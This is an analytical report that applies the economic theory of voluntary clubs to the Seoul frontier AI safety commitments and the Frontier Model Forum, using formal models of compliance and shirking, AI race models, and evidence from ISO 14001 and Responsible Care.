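# The club theory of voluntary programs applied to frontier AI safety commitments

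## Voluntary clubs and the two AI groupings

A voluntary club is a program that firms join by choice, accepting duties beyond the law in return for a benefit that only members get. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some environmental programs change what companies do while others only improve their image. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, now has two groupings that look like such clubs, and no law requires a company to belong to either. One is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), a set of promises about severe risks that AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. The other is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit that four AI developers founded in July 2023.

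### Why careful firms go unrewarded

A developer that does safety work has to pay staff, use computing power that could have gone into training, and sometimes delay a release, but most of the benefit goes to other people. A model that refuses to help someone build a weapon protects the public, few of whom paid for it. It also protects rival developers, because an accident at one company could turn voters and legislators against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one firm's carelessness brings on a new "AI winter" and the whole industry contracts or collapses. The careless firm would bear only part of that loss, so the paper predicts that firms will take much less care than is efficient.

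Some firms might still pay for safety if their stakeholders (customers, investors, staff, insurers, governments and the public) rewarded them for it. But stakeholders cannot see inside the firm. A buyer who reads two developers' accounts of their safety testing has little way to tell which one tested properly. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2013) treat this as a market failure in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programs. Some firms would bear the cost of good conduct in exchange for appreciation, and some stakeholders would gladly give it, but the exchange never happens because stakeholders cannot tell which firms deserve it.

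A firm can promise on its own to behave responsibly, but outsiders have reason to discount the promise, since they cannot check it and the firm can go back on it. A club starts with a modest advantage because the rules of a shared program are harder for any single firm to rewrite.

How much AI developers care about reputation is partly guesswork. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they care a great deal, because they hope to sell large-scale automation of office work to corporations, including those in regulated industries, and such customers are wary. The argument is a plausible forecast of the market rather than a measurement of it. Even if it holds, a reputation for reliable products differs from a reputation for guarding against catastrophe.

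### Four types of goods

The theory gets its name from the way economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for another, and excludable if someone can keep non-payers from using it. Together, these properties give four types of goods.

| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a sandwich | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
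| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: national defence |

Few real goods fit neatly into one category. An empty road is nonrival, as the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) points out, but at rush hour every extra driver slows the others.

A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good, since nobody can limit it to those who helped bring it about. The AI industry's good reputation is much the same for developers, because all of them benefit from it, including those that did nothing to earn it. Being able to claim membership in a grouping is different, because only members can truthfully do so. A grouping that only improves the industry's reputation gives outsiders no reason to join. Potoski and Prakash note that some trade associations respond to this problem by making their safety or environmental program compulsory for all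 members.

### From swimming pools to reputations

The economist James Buchanan introduced the idea of club goods in a 1965 article, "An Economic Theory of Clubs", using a swimming pool as his example. People who want to swim but not to own a pool can share one, but they have to decide how big it should be and how many members to admit. Suppose a pool costs $60,000 a year and 100 members pay $600 each. A 101st member would save each of the others about $6. If each of them would accept the extra crowding for less than that, they gain by admitting the newcomer. They should keep admitting people until the saving from one more member equals the nuisance of the added crowding.

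Let $b(x,n)$ be the value one member puts on a pool of size $x$ shared by $n$ people, and $C(x)$ its cost. With equal shares, each member's net benefit is $b(x,n) - C(x)/n$. For a given pool, membership is right when the amount each member saves by adding one more, roughly $C(x)/n^2$, equals the value each loses to the added crowding, $-\partial b/\partial n$. For a given membership, the pool is the right size when the members' combined value for a little more of it, $n\,\partial b/\partial x$, equals the extra cost, $C'(x)$. The right pool size and the right membership depend on each other, so the club has to find them together. Equal shares are a simplification. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea, stresses that Buchanan wanted each member to pay according to what the good was worth to that member.

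Exclusion is essential to Buchanan's theory of clubs. He called it "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion", and reasoned that people will hesitate to share costs if they expect to enjoy the benefit without paying. He was more hopeful about small groups than most economists of his time. He thought that people in a large group take everyone else's behaviour as given and hold back, while people in a small group watch each other, adjust, and are more likely to keep their word. Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources gives this some support. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported that people who were merely allowed to talk to each other overharvested less than game theory predicts. A handful of AI developers is a small group, but Buchanan did not think goodwill was enough even in small groups, and he wanted property rights that would let a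 club exclude free riders.

Potoski and Prakash adapted the club model to a different purpose. Swimmers form a club to get a pool, which the club itself provides. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) describes "green clubs", in which firms pay for measures that mostly benefit other people, such as cutting pollution further than the law requires, and stakeholders reward them with goodwill. Members may also pay a fee, but their main expense is meeting the club standards, which are whatever members must do. A green club can offer members only the use of its name, and customers, investors and regulators decide what that is worth.

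Crowding also works differently in voluntary clubs. One firm's use of the club's name doesn't diminish it for the others, and a longer list of member firms can even make the name more valuable by making it better known. Potoski and Prakash compare this to a language, which is more worth learning the more people speak it. They acknowledge that the comparison fails as membership approaches the whole industry, because if every firm belongs, membership no longer identifies the careful ones.

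Another problem is shirking, which means enjoying the benefits of membership without meeting the standards. Enough of it will ruin the program's reputation for every member. Programs can guard against shirking with enforcement rules, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, required disclosure and sanctions. All of these cost money, and they doubt that any single combination suits every program.

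The sponsor, the body that creates a club and sets its rules, can also break its commitments. It could earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly relax them, because reputations tend to outlast the conduct that earned them. It could also tighten the standards once members have spent too much to leave. Some sponsors limit their own power to do either by giving outsiders a say over the rules or by requiring a supermajority to change them.

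### Four problems for any program

The 2013 review organises the research around four problems a program has to solve: finding a sponsor, recruiting firms, stopping shirking, and getting stakeholders to reward members.

Finding a sponsor is difficult because creating a club is expensive and anyone who wants one can wait for somebody else to pay. Trade associations tend to sponsor a program when it would protect the industry's reputation or head off regulation. The largest firms usually lead, since they have the most to lose from a competitor's accident. Potoski and Prakash trace the chemical and forestry programs to such firms. Governments sponsor programs because doing so is often cheaper than writing and enforcing rules. Campaign groups sponsor them when they think the law is too weak.

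To be worth joining, a club must offer a benefit that outsiders cannot get. Strict standards earn more goodwill but make membership more burdensome, so fewer firms join, while lax standards attract more firms but may change nothing. Trade bodies face an unusual version of this choice because the firms that must follow the rules generally help write them.

The remedy for shirking depends on its cause. A firm may shirk because nobody is checking, because it never absorbed the program's norm, or because it lacks the staff and knowledge to comply. Audits and sanctions address the first cause but do little for a small company that does not know how to meet the standard. Incapacity is a weak excuse for the richest AI developers, at least for duties they already know how to carry out.

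The fourth problem is that stakeholders may not reward members even when members meet their obligations. They may punish a firm for staying out without rewarding it for belonging, disbelieve the program's claims, or leave it to other stakeholders to pay for good conduct. Potoski and Prakash find that programs have the best prospects when buyers get a private benefit as well as the public one. For example, people buy organic food partly for their health, and buyers of products with the American government's Energy Star label can expect lower electricity bills. Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. A bank will pay for a carefully tested model because it may avoid an embarrassing failure, but it has much less reason to pay extra to make strangers safer from a biological weapon.

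Two other accounts of voluntary programs compete with the club view. The sociological account holds that programs work by spreading know-how and norms among professionals, so audits and penalties matter less. The preemption account holds that firms set up programs to persuade governments that new law is unnecessary. Potoski and Prakash accept that both accounts describe some cases, but argue that the preemption account cannot explain why campaign groups critical of business set up their own programs. That argument helps little here, because no campaign group sponsors either AI grouping. Their other reply applies better here. They judge a program by whether it changes how firms behave, whatever its founders wanted.

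### The Seoul Commitments and the Forum

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies initially signed up. They ranged from the big American developers to Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) states the purpose as "safe and trustworthy AI". The central promise is that each signatory will publish a safety framework setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service,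 identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some supporters hoped from the beginning that the pledge would fix the information problem. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed it, but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

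Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In a joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they described it as a "new industry body" to promote the safe and responsible development of frontier models. They listed four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge about risks, and support for applications that address problems such as climate change and cancer. The founders were to arrange the charter, funding and executive board themselves. The Forum later admitted Amazon and Meta, after each had shown that it worked on frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. Its remit has since narrowed. In *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, the Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit" concerned with significant risks to public safety and national security, and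 its core mandates no longer include the work on climate and cancer.

Governments sponsor one grouping, a pledge, while the firms themselves sponsor the other, a trade body. This difference affects how nearly every part of the theory applies. Unlike a trade body, governments can reward or regulate signatories. A trade body can offer its members continuing services, but stakeholders have more reason to suspect that an industry sponsor will let standards slip. On the day the Forum launched, Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* the worry that companies might help write lax rules for themselves. One interviewee thought that policymakers, not the organisation, were responsible for preventing this.

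The Forum also partly resembles Buchanan's original club. When members exchange findings about risks, they produce a good for their own use, like swimmers sharing a pool, and they could benefit from it even if no customer had ever heard of the Forum. The Seoul Commitments are closer to a green club, since a signatory's most likely benefit from the pledge itself is a better reputation.

All six Forum members named above were among the original 16 signatories in Seoul. According to Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, every major frontier lab except xAI is a Forum member, and xAI signed the Seoul Commitments. Membership in either group therefore does little to distinguish the leading American developers from one another.

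### Earlier work on frontier AI

No published work appears to have applied Potoski and Prakash's theory to either grouping. The closest work is probably *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), which draws eight lessons from industry safety programs in aviation and nuclear power and uses them to make recommendations for bodies such as the Forum. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treated responsible development as a problem of cooperation between firms. The closest formal work is *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a game-theoretic model of an AI race in which developers can commit to acting safely and face sanctions if they break that commitment.

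*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses several regimes against six criteria from political theory and rates voluntary commitments by frontier labs, including the Seoul commitments, as "failing" on four. One of the four is legitimacy, which they fail because no democratic body authorised the arrangement. Legitimacy is separate from whether the commitments change conduct, and a program could achieve either without the other. The word "club" can also mislead, because the "governance clubs" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) are groups of like-minded countries, not firms.

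This report applies the general theory to the public record of the two groupings, and the fit is imperfect. Researchers tested the theory mainly on large programs with measurable results. The most studied is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which had about 250,000 participating facilities by 2010. Researchers could compare its members with non-members on emissions and legal violations. The AI groupings have a few dozen members at most, and nobody has an equally convenient measure of how much catastrophic risk a developer has avoided.

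## Why a firm joins, complies or shirks

A firm considering a voluntary club can stay out, join and meet the standards, or join and shirk. Which option is best for the firm depends on a few quantities, and a simple model of them explains much of what can go wrong.

### The joining and compliance conditions

Let $c$ be the cost of complying, not counting anything the firm would have done without the club. Membership is a credential when people who cannot observe a firm's conduct use it as evidence that the conduct is safe. Let $V$ be the value of the credential when every member complies. If only a share $s$ of the members comply, stakeholders have less reason to trust the credential, and the simplest assumption is that its value falls in proportion, to $sV$. Let $q$ be the chance that the club catches a shirker and takes away the credential, and $F$ any further penalty the shirker then pays.

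| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Stay out | $0$ |
| Join and comply | $sV - c$ |
| Join and shirk | $(1-q)sV - qF$ |

Joining and complying pays when $sV \ge c$. Complying beats shirking when $sV - c \ge (1-q)sV - qF$, which simplifies to

$$q(sV + F) \ge c.$$

The left side is what a shirker can expect to lose, and the right side is what it saves.

With invented values of $V = 60$ and $c = 40$, full compliance and no further penalty, $q$ must reach 2/3, so the club has to catch two shirkers in three. If only 80% comply, the club's name is worth 48 and $q$ must reach 5/6. Once compliance falls below two thirds, the name is worth less than the 40 a shirker saves, and even certain detection won't deter shirking without a further penalty. If the club catches only one shirker in five ($q = 0.2$), then even with full compliance $F$ must be at least 140, or three and a half times what the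 shirker saved.

Penalties have a limit, though, because they make shirking less attractive without making membership more attractive. A firm that expects fewer than two thirds of members to comply would rather leave than pay 40 for a name worth less than that, however large the fine for shirking.

Firms also differ in $c$, and this determines which firms a weak club attracts. Suppose $q = 0.2$, there is no further penalty, and stakeholders still trust the club's name fully. A shirker's expected payoff is then 48, so a member complies only if its compliance cost is 12 or less. A developer that already does nearly everything the club asks will join, comply and change very little. A careless developer with a compliance cost of 70 would never join an honestly run club, but it will join this one and shirk. Economists call this adverse selection, because weak policing attracts the firms that most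 need the club's good name without deserving it.

### How shirking spreads

A hypothetical club of ten has the same values of $V$ and $c$, catches shirkers three times in four and imposes no further penalty. When all ten comply, a shirker would save 40 and expect to lose 45, so nobody shirks. If one member shirks anyway, the name's value falls to 54 and the expected loss to 40.5, which is just enough to keep the others complying. If a second member shirks, the name's value falls to 48 and the expected loss to 36. The remaining members would then do better to shirk, and each one that does so makes the name worth less to the rest.

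The tipping point is the share of compliant members at which the two sides of the compliance condition are equal:

$$s^* = \frac{c/q - F}{V}.$$

Here it is 8/9. Better detection or a stiffer penalty lowers it, and a further penalty of 10 would be enough for this club to survive the second shirker. If firms expect everyone to shirk, the club's name is worthless, so no firm has anything to lose by shirking and they all do. The same rules can therefore produce a club that works or one that doesn't, depending on how it starts.

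Shirking can also spread by raising the cost of compliance for other firms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when one AI lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. A lab that keeps testing for another month may lose customers to the one that stopped. In the club of ten, a rise in $c$ from 40 to 46 would start the unravelling, even if stakeholders had not noticed anything wrong.

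### The Green Clubs model

The simple model takes the club's standard and size as given. In their working paper *Green Clubs* (2010), a work of formal economics, Klaas van 't Veld and Matthew Kotchen let the sponsor choose both. Potoski and Prakash later published a review with the same title.

In the model, identical firms each make one unit of a product, and an equal number of identical consumers each buy one. A firm can produce in a conventional way or a greener one, where $\theta$ measures how green its production is and $\alpha\theta$ is the extra cost. The buyer of a greener product gets a private benefit $f(\theta)$, such as better health or a clearer conscience, which increases with $\theta$ at a diminishing rate. Everyone, buyer or not, also gets a public benefit from the total amount of green production. Buyers cannot see how a firm produces, so without a certificate no firm can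 charge extra for greener production, and none adopts it.

A single club certifies its members at one standard $\theta$, and they share its running costs equally. With $n$ members, each pays $k(n)$. This cost falls at first, as more firms share the fixed costs, and later rises, for instance because a large membership is harder to monitor.

If any firm that meets the standard may join, firms keep joining until

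$$f(\theta) - \alpha\theta - k(n) = 0,$$

at which point membership earns them nothing. Two kinds of neglect push this size away from the best one for society. A newcomer ignores the extra running costs it imposes on existing members, which tends to make the club too big. This is the crowding problem from Buchanan's swimming pool. Consumers, meanwhile, ignore the public benefit when deciding what to buy, because they will enjoy it whether they pay or not. Their free riding tends to make the club too small. The two errors cancel out only at one particular level of public benefit. Below that level crowding dominates, and above it free riding does.

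A government could correct both with an entry fee equal to the crowding cost of a new member minus the public benefit it brings. Where the public benefit is larger, the government would pay firms to join. But van 't Veld and Kotchen doubt that most governments can do this, since a government often resorts to a voluntary club because it lacks the support for anything stronger, and equal-treatment rules prevent it from turning away firms that qualify. They compare a government under these limits with the other possible sponsors.

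| Sponsor | Goal | Standard | Number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that can neither limit nor subsidise entry | Social welfare | Stricter than an industry club's | Every firm that finds it worth joining |
| Campaign group | The most public benefit | Same as the government's | Same as the government's |
| Industry body that can refuse members | The highest profit per member | Stops where buyers would no longer pay for a stricter one | Fewer, at the lowest running cost per member |
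| Industry body that must admit all comers | The highest profit per member | No club | None |

The government and the campaign group end up with the same club because open entry removes all the private gains, leaving only the public benefit to maximise. An industry body counts its members' profits but ignores the public benefit, so it sets its standard too low whenever there is any public benefit. If competition law forbids it to turn firms away, open entry removes the profit and with it the reason to start a club. A government might sensibly waive that law, but only when the public benefit is small enough that the profits matter more.

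Protection against an AI catastrophe is close to the opposite case, since almost all of the benefit is public. In the model, an industry sponsor such as the Forum would then set its standard too low. A government or campaign group would do better but, once the public benefit is large enough, would still have a lower standard and fewer members than society needs. The model also assumes that buyers will pay more than the cost of the first small improvement. If AI developers' customers won't pay that much for this protection, no club will form to win their business, and some other stakeholder has to reward firms for joining.

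### What imperfect monitoring changes

Van 't Veld and Kotchen then drop the assumption that the club catches every shirker. In each period it catches one with probability $q$ and expels it for good. If each member pays $mq$ for monitoring and values next period's money at $\delta$ times this period's, members comply when

$$f(\theta) - \alpha\theta - k(n) - mq \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\delta)(1-q)}{q}\,\alpha\theta.$$

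The left side is a compliant member's profit in each period. Membership has to stay profitable, because the threat of expulsion doesn't deter a firm that earns nothing from belonging.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, ignoring running and monitoring costs, a compliant member earns 20 a period and a shirker saves 40. With $q = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the right side comes to 16, and members comply without any fine. An expelled firm loses future membership worth 180 today, which exceeds the penalty of 140 required in the one-period model. If $\delta$ is 0.8, future membership is worth only 80 and the arrangement fails. The threat of expulsion can thus supply much of the penalty $F$ in a long-lived club, provided that members care enough about future membership. A developer that expects the contest for AI leadership to end in a few years may not care enough.

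Expulsion may also be the only punishment available. A firm can usually resign from a voluntary club rather than pay a fine, so a larger $F$ has to come from an obligation the firm cannot escape by resigning, such as one set by contract or law.

The outcome then depends on whether buyers find out about expulsions. If they don't, and the club must admit every applicant, firms keep joining until complying is no longer profitable enough to deter cheating. Buyers who understand this will distrust any such club that monitors imperfectly. If buyers do see expulsions, firms stop joining before the club gets that large, because they know that overcrowding would lead to cheating, then expulsions, and finally the loss of the club's customers. A sponsor may deliberately choose imperfect monitoring because it keeps the club small and profitable while members still comply. This result assumes that buyers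 reason very carefully. The more modest practical implication is that both government and industry sponsors gain from publicising their enforcement.

The cost of catching shirkers depends on what the club certifies. One inspection may be enough to tell whether an appliance is easy to recycle, but checking how a farm grows its coffee takes repeated visits. Checking frontier AI safety is more like checking the farm, because many safety precautions are things a developer does inside the company over months.

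### Strict standards and long rosters

In the *Green Clubs* model with open entry, a stricter standard attracts more firms to a club at first, because buyers will pay more than the extra cost of meeting it. Past a certain point they won't, and each further tightening drives firms away. An industry club sets its standard at that point. A campaign group sets a stricter one, because it cares about the standard multiplied by the number of members. It stops when tightening the standard by 1% would reduce membership by 1%.

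Potoski and Prakash use the same multiplication to compare programs. In another invented example, twenty firms that each improve by 5 units achieve 100 in total, while six that each improve by 20 achieve 120. Improvement is measured against what a firm would otherwise have done, so a strict club whose members were all careful already adds little, and a laggard that reforms can contribute more than a leader. The strict club's standard may still be useful for sorting firms, even if it doesn't change them.

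The number of firms that join also affects what an outsider can learn from membership. Suppose four of the ten developers in an industry are careful, and a buyer cannot tell which. A buyer who picks at random has a 40% chance of finding a careful one. If only the four careful developers join a club, picking a member raises that chance to 100%. If all ten join and none changes its behavior, the chance is still 40% and the credential is useless. If all ten join and comply, the public is much safer, but the buyer still cannot use membership to identify the leaders.

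A club that everyone joins can still have some influence on firms if stakeholders punish those that stay out. In the model, $V$ is then the punishment a member avoids. Avoiding it gives a firm good reason to sign but little reason to comply, unless stakeholders treat an exposed shirker as harshly as a firm that never joined.

A program can ease the trade-off by offering several levels of membership. The LEED program for buildings has four, from Certified up to Platinum, so that a weak performer can join without gaining the reputation of a strong one. A similar scheme for AI developers would need outsiders who could verify which level each firm met, because otherwise every firm would claim the top one.

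### A few firms and one shared accident

The compliance condition above treats each firm as too small to affect the club's reputation. In a club of six, however, one shirker lowers the compliant share to 5/6, which damages the reputation it is trying to exploit. With $V = 60$, $c = 40$ and no further penalty, that reputation is worth 50 to the shirker instead of 60, so the detection rate needed to deter it falls from 67% to 60%. In a club of 20, the number of companies that have signed the Seoul Commitments, the rate falls only to 65%. In both cases, the effect depends on stakeholders noticing that compliance has fallen.

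The steady decline from $V$ to $sV$ may be too gradual. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which draws on a case study of European chlorine producers, suggests that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. If so, the first member caught shirking could destroy the credential's value. Members would have a strong reason to monitor each other before that happened, but no reason to comply afterwards.

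An accident at one firm can hurt others, even when they belong to no club. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes a "reputation commons", in which outsiders who cannot tell firms apart blame all of them for the failings of one. It cites studies of share prices. When one drug company recalled a product, shares in a portfolio of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company issuing the recall. Electrical utilities lost market value after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The founding chairman of the nuclear operators' safety institute later said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

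This shared danger gives each firm some reason to be careful. Suppose compliance lowers the chance of a serious accident at a firm by two percentage points, and such an accident would cost each of six firms 500. Complying is then worth 10 to the firm itself and 10 to each of its five rivals. The total of 60 exceeds the cost of 40, so all six would gain if all six complied, but each firm counts only its own 10. That private benefit lowers the detection rate needed in the club of six from 60% to 40%. It gives a firm no reason to join, however, because a careful outsider gets the same 10.

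If an accident cost each firm 2,000, complying would be profitable even without a credential or monitoring. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once an accident is large enough to wipe out its value, the prospect of a worse one gives it no further financial reason to take care.

Shared blame can also make a credential more valuable. If stakeholders trust the credential, members may escape some of the punishment after an accident at a firm outside the club. This protection would be worth little to members of the Forum, because nearly all the leading American developers belong. A major accident would probably happen at a member firm and damage the Forum's reputation along with the industry's.

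### When the lead is worth more than the name

Some club standards cost mainly money and staff time. Others cost a developer its place in the race, for instance by requiring it to hold back a model while a rival releases one. Let $R$ be the value of the lead that a firm gives up by complying. The compliance condition becomes

$$q(sV + F) \ge c + R.$$

If $R$ is 200 in the running example, deterring shirking takes a further penalty of 180 even when detection is certain, and 1,140 when $q = 0.2$. A firm that meant to comply would not join, because it would pay 240 for a name worth 60.

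How strong the pull of the race is in reality is hard to measure, but economists have begun to model it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a few labs that choose how much computing power to put into making their models more capable. The first to reach very advanced AI has the best chance of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative risk before a lab will accept it. For $N$ competing labs the answer is

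$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains $N$ because a lab bears only one $N$th of the danger that its own speed creates. The second comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals. With three labs and Gan's chosen values, a month's delay must cut the risk by 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. Under a common rule binding all three, 0.25 would be enough.

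One lab's restraint therefore achieves little. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only partly and the chance falls to 57%. A common rule holding all three to that pace would cut it to 6%. A voluntary pledge to do the same would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

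These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research, so the strong pull of the prize is partly an assumption. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the reduction needed per month is 1.7 points, still about seven times the figure for a common rule. The labs in Gan's model also gain nothing from a good reputation. The model estimates how much a credential would have to offset but does not show whether one could.

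A club that doesn't limit speed might still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs race faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, such an accord can make development safer without slowing it. Safety duties of this kind are also easier for a club to sustain than limits on speed, because a member gives up less of its lead by meeting them.

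Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Having many members helps a club become better known, but competition among many developers makes its standards harder to keep.

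Economists disagree about whether greater danger would make firms more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect" in which a shared catastrophe harms a firm whether the firm or a rival causes it, so the loss doesn't affect when the firm chooses to deploy. Firms may then rush to deploy even when they expect to lose money. The paper proposes sharing the prize so that winning matters less.

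Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result, largely because a leading firm in its model can reduce the danger by slowing down. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge. Let $a$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and $b$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the overall risk from racing is below $(1-g)(a-b)$, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above $(1-g)a$, a safe pace is stable and permanent racing is not. Between these thresholds, either can happen.

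In their example, $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Both firms would prefer the safe pace. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing on. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the club of ten. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, so the safety research that the Forum promotes could make restraint easier to sustain even if the Forum never disciplined anyone.

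In this middle range, the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating. Rivals impose this penalty, and a firm can't escape it by resigning from a club. Unlike the sanctions in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, which apply to firms that break a pledge, it requires no pledge. But it works only if rivals discover the cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm can hide its newest models for a fixed period before release. If safety advances at half a firm's top speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. When the risk is only moderate, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Letting outside evaluators track models before release would shorten the delay.

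## How earlier voluntary programs performed

Environmental programs provide the best evidence on how voluntary clubs work, because many American factories have to report their pollution. Comparing members with non-members can answer two different questions: whether cleaner firms are more likely to join a program, and whether joining reduces a firm's pollution. If a program's members pollute 20% less than other firms, they may have been cleaner before they joined.

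Let $D$ be how much better members perform than non-members, $E$ the improvement that joining caused, and $S$ the difference that would have existed anyway. Then

$$D = E + S.$$

Researchers can measure $D$ directly, and a buyer looking for a clean firm needs only $D$. To find $E$, researchers have to estimate how members would have behaved outside the program, which Potoski and Prakash consider the more stringent test of a program. $S$ can be negative because some programs attract firms with worse records.

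### ISO 14001

The ISO 14001 standard requires a facility to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. It doesn't set limits on pollution. A facility may declare that it meets the standard, but to be certified it must pass an outside audit, which it repeats every year. In the program's early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost each facility from $25,000 to more than $100,000.

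Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. Over 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were out of compliance with clean air rules an average of 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the others.

That difference is small, but the certified facilities were not typical. Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities would join, using their size, emissions, past compliance, inspections and neighbourhoods. Accounting for the decision to join and each facility's earlier record, they then estimated that certification reduced the share of time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year.

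In the equation, $D$ is 1.1 points, $E$ is 7.7 and $S$ is −6.6. The model implies that the certified facilities would otherwise have been out of compliance about 19% of the time. Most of the estimated benefit depends on this figure, which nobody could observe. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 14 points. In addition, a facility certified late in 2001 would have built up most of its measured record before certification. The study is reasonable evidence that certification helped, but its evidence for the size of the effect is weak.

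The facilities most likely to join had middling records. Those out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for those that had always complied and those that never had. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the best facilities may already have had good reputations and the worst may have found the standard too expensive. Among facilities that had always complied, the estimated benefit was 6.5 points, somewhat less than for the whole sample. Admitting only facilities with good records would have made membership a better guide for outsiders, but it would have excluded the facilities with the most to gain.

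Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the outside audit guarded against deliberate shirking. Because ISO 14001 had no obvious way to punish members, Potoski and Prakash think the audit may explain why the program succeeded. Their data cannot confirm this, because they did not compare audited members with unaudited ones. The gains were in compliance with existing law, at facilities that government inspectors already visited, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the program would have worked if the law had been weaker.

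Studies of pollution itself had similar results. In their later review, Potoski and Prakash report that ISO 14001 improved environmental performance, "albeit modestly", in studies from the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry set up its program, Responsible Care, in 1989. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the program compulsory for its roughly 180 members. Jennifer Nash, a researcher on corporate regulation, notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusts.

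King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain procedures and staff but set no targets for results. A firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently fell short, but it had never expelled one for this. A board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, because it often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

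These features made Responsible Care a good test of the sociological account of voluntary programs. If shame, shared norms and the exchange of know-how are enough to change firms, members should have improved without penalties. King and Lenox found in one analysis that members cut pollution more slowly than other firms, and in another, which relied on plants whose membership changed, that the program had no statistically significant effect. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

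In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this evidence was too weak to settle the matter. The first analysis did not correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't, and few plants in the second changed membership status. The output figures were also unreliable, because a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

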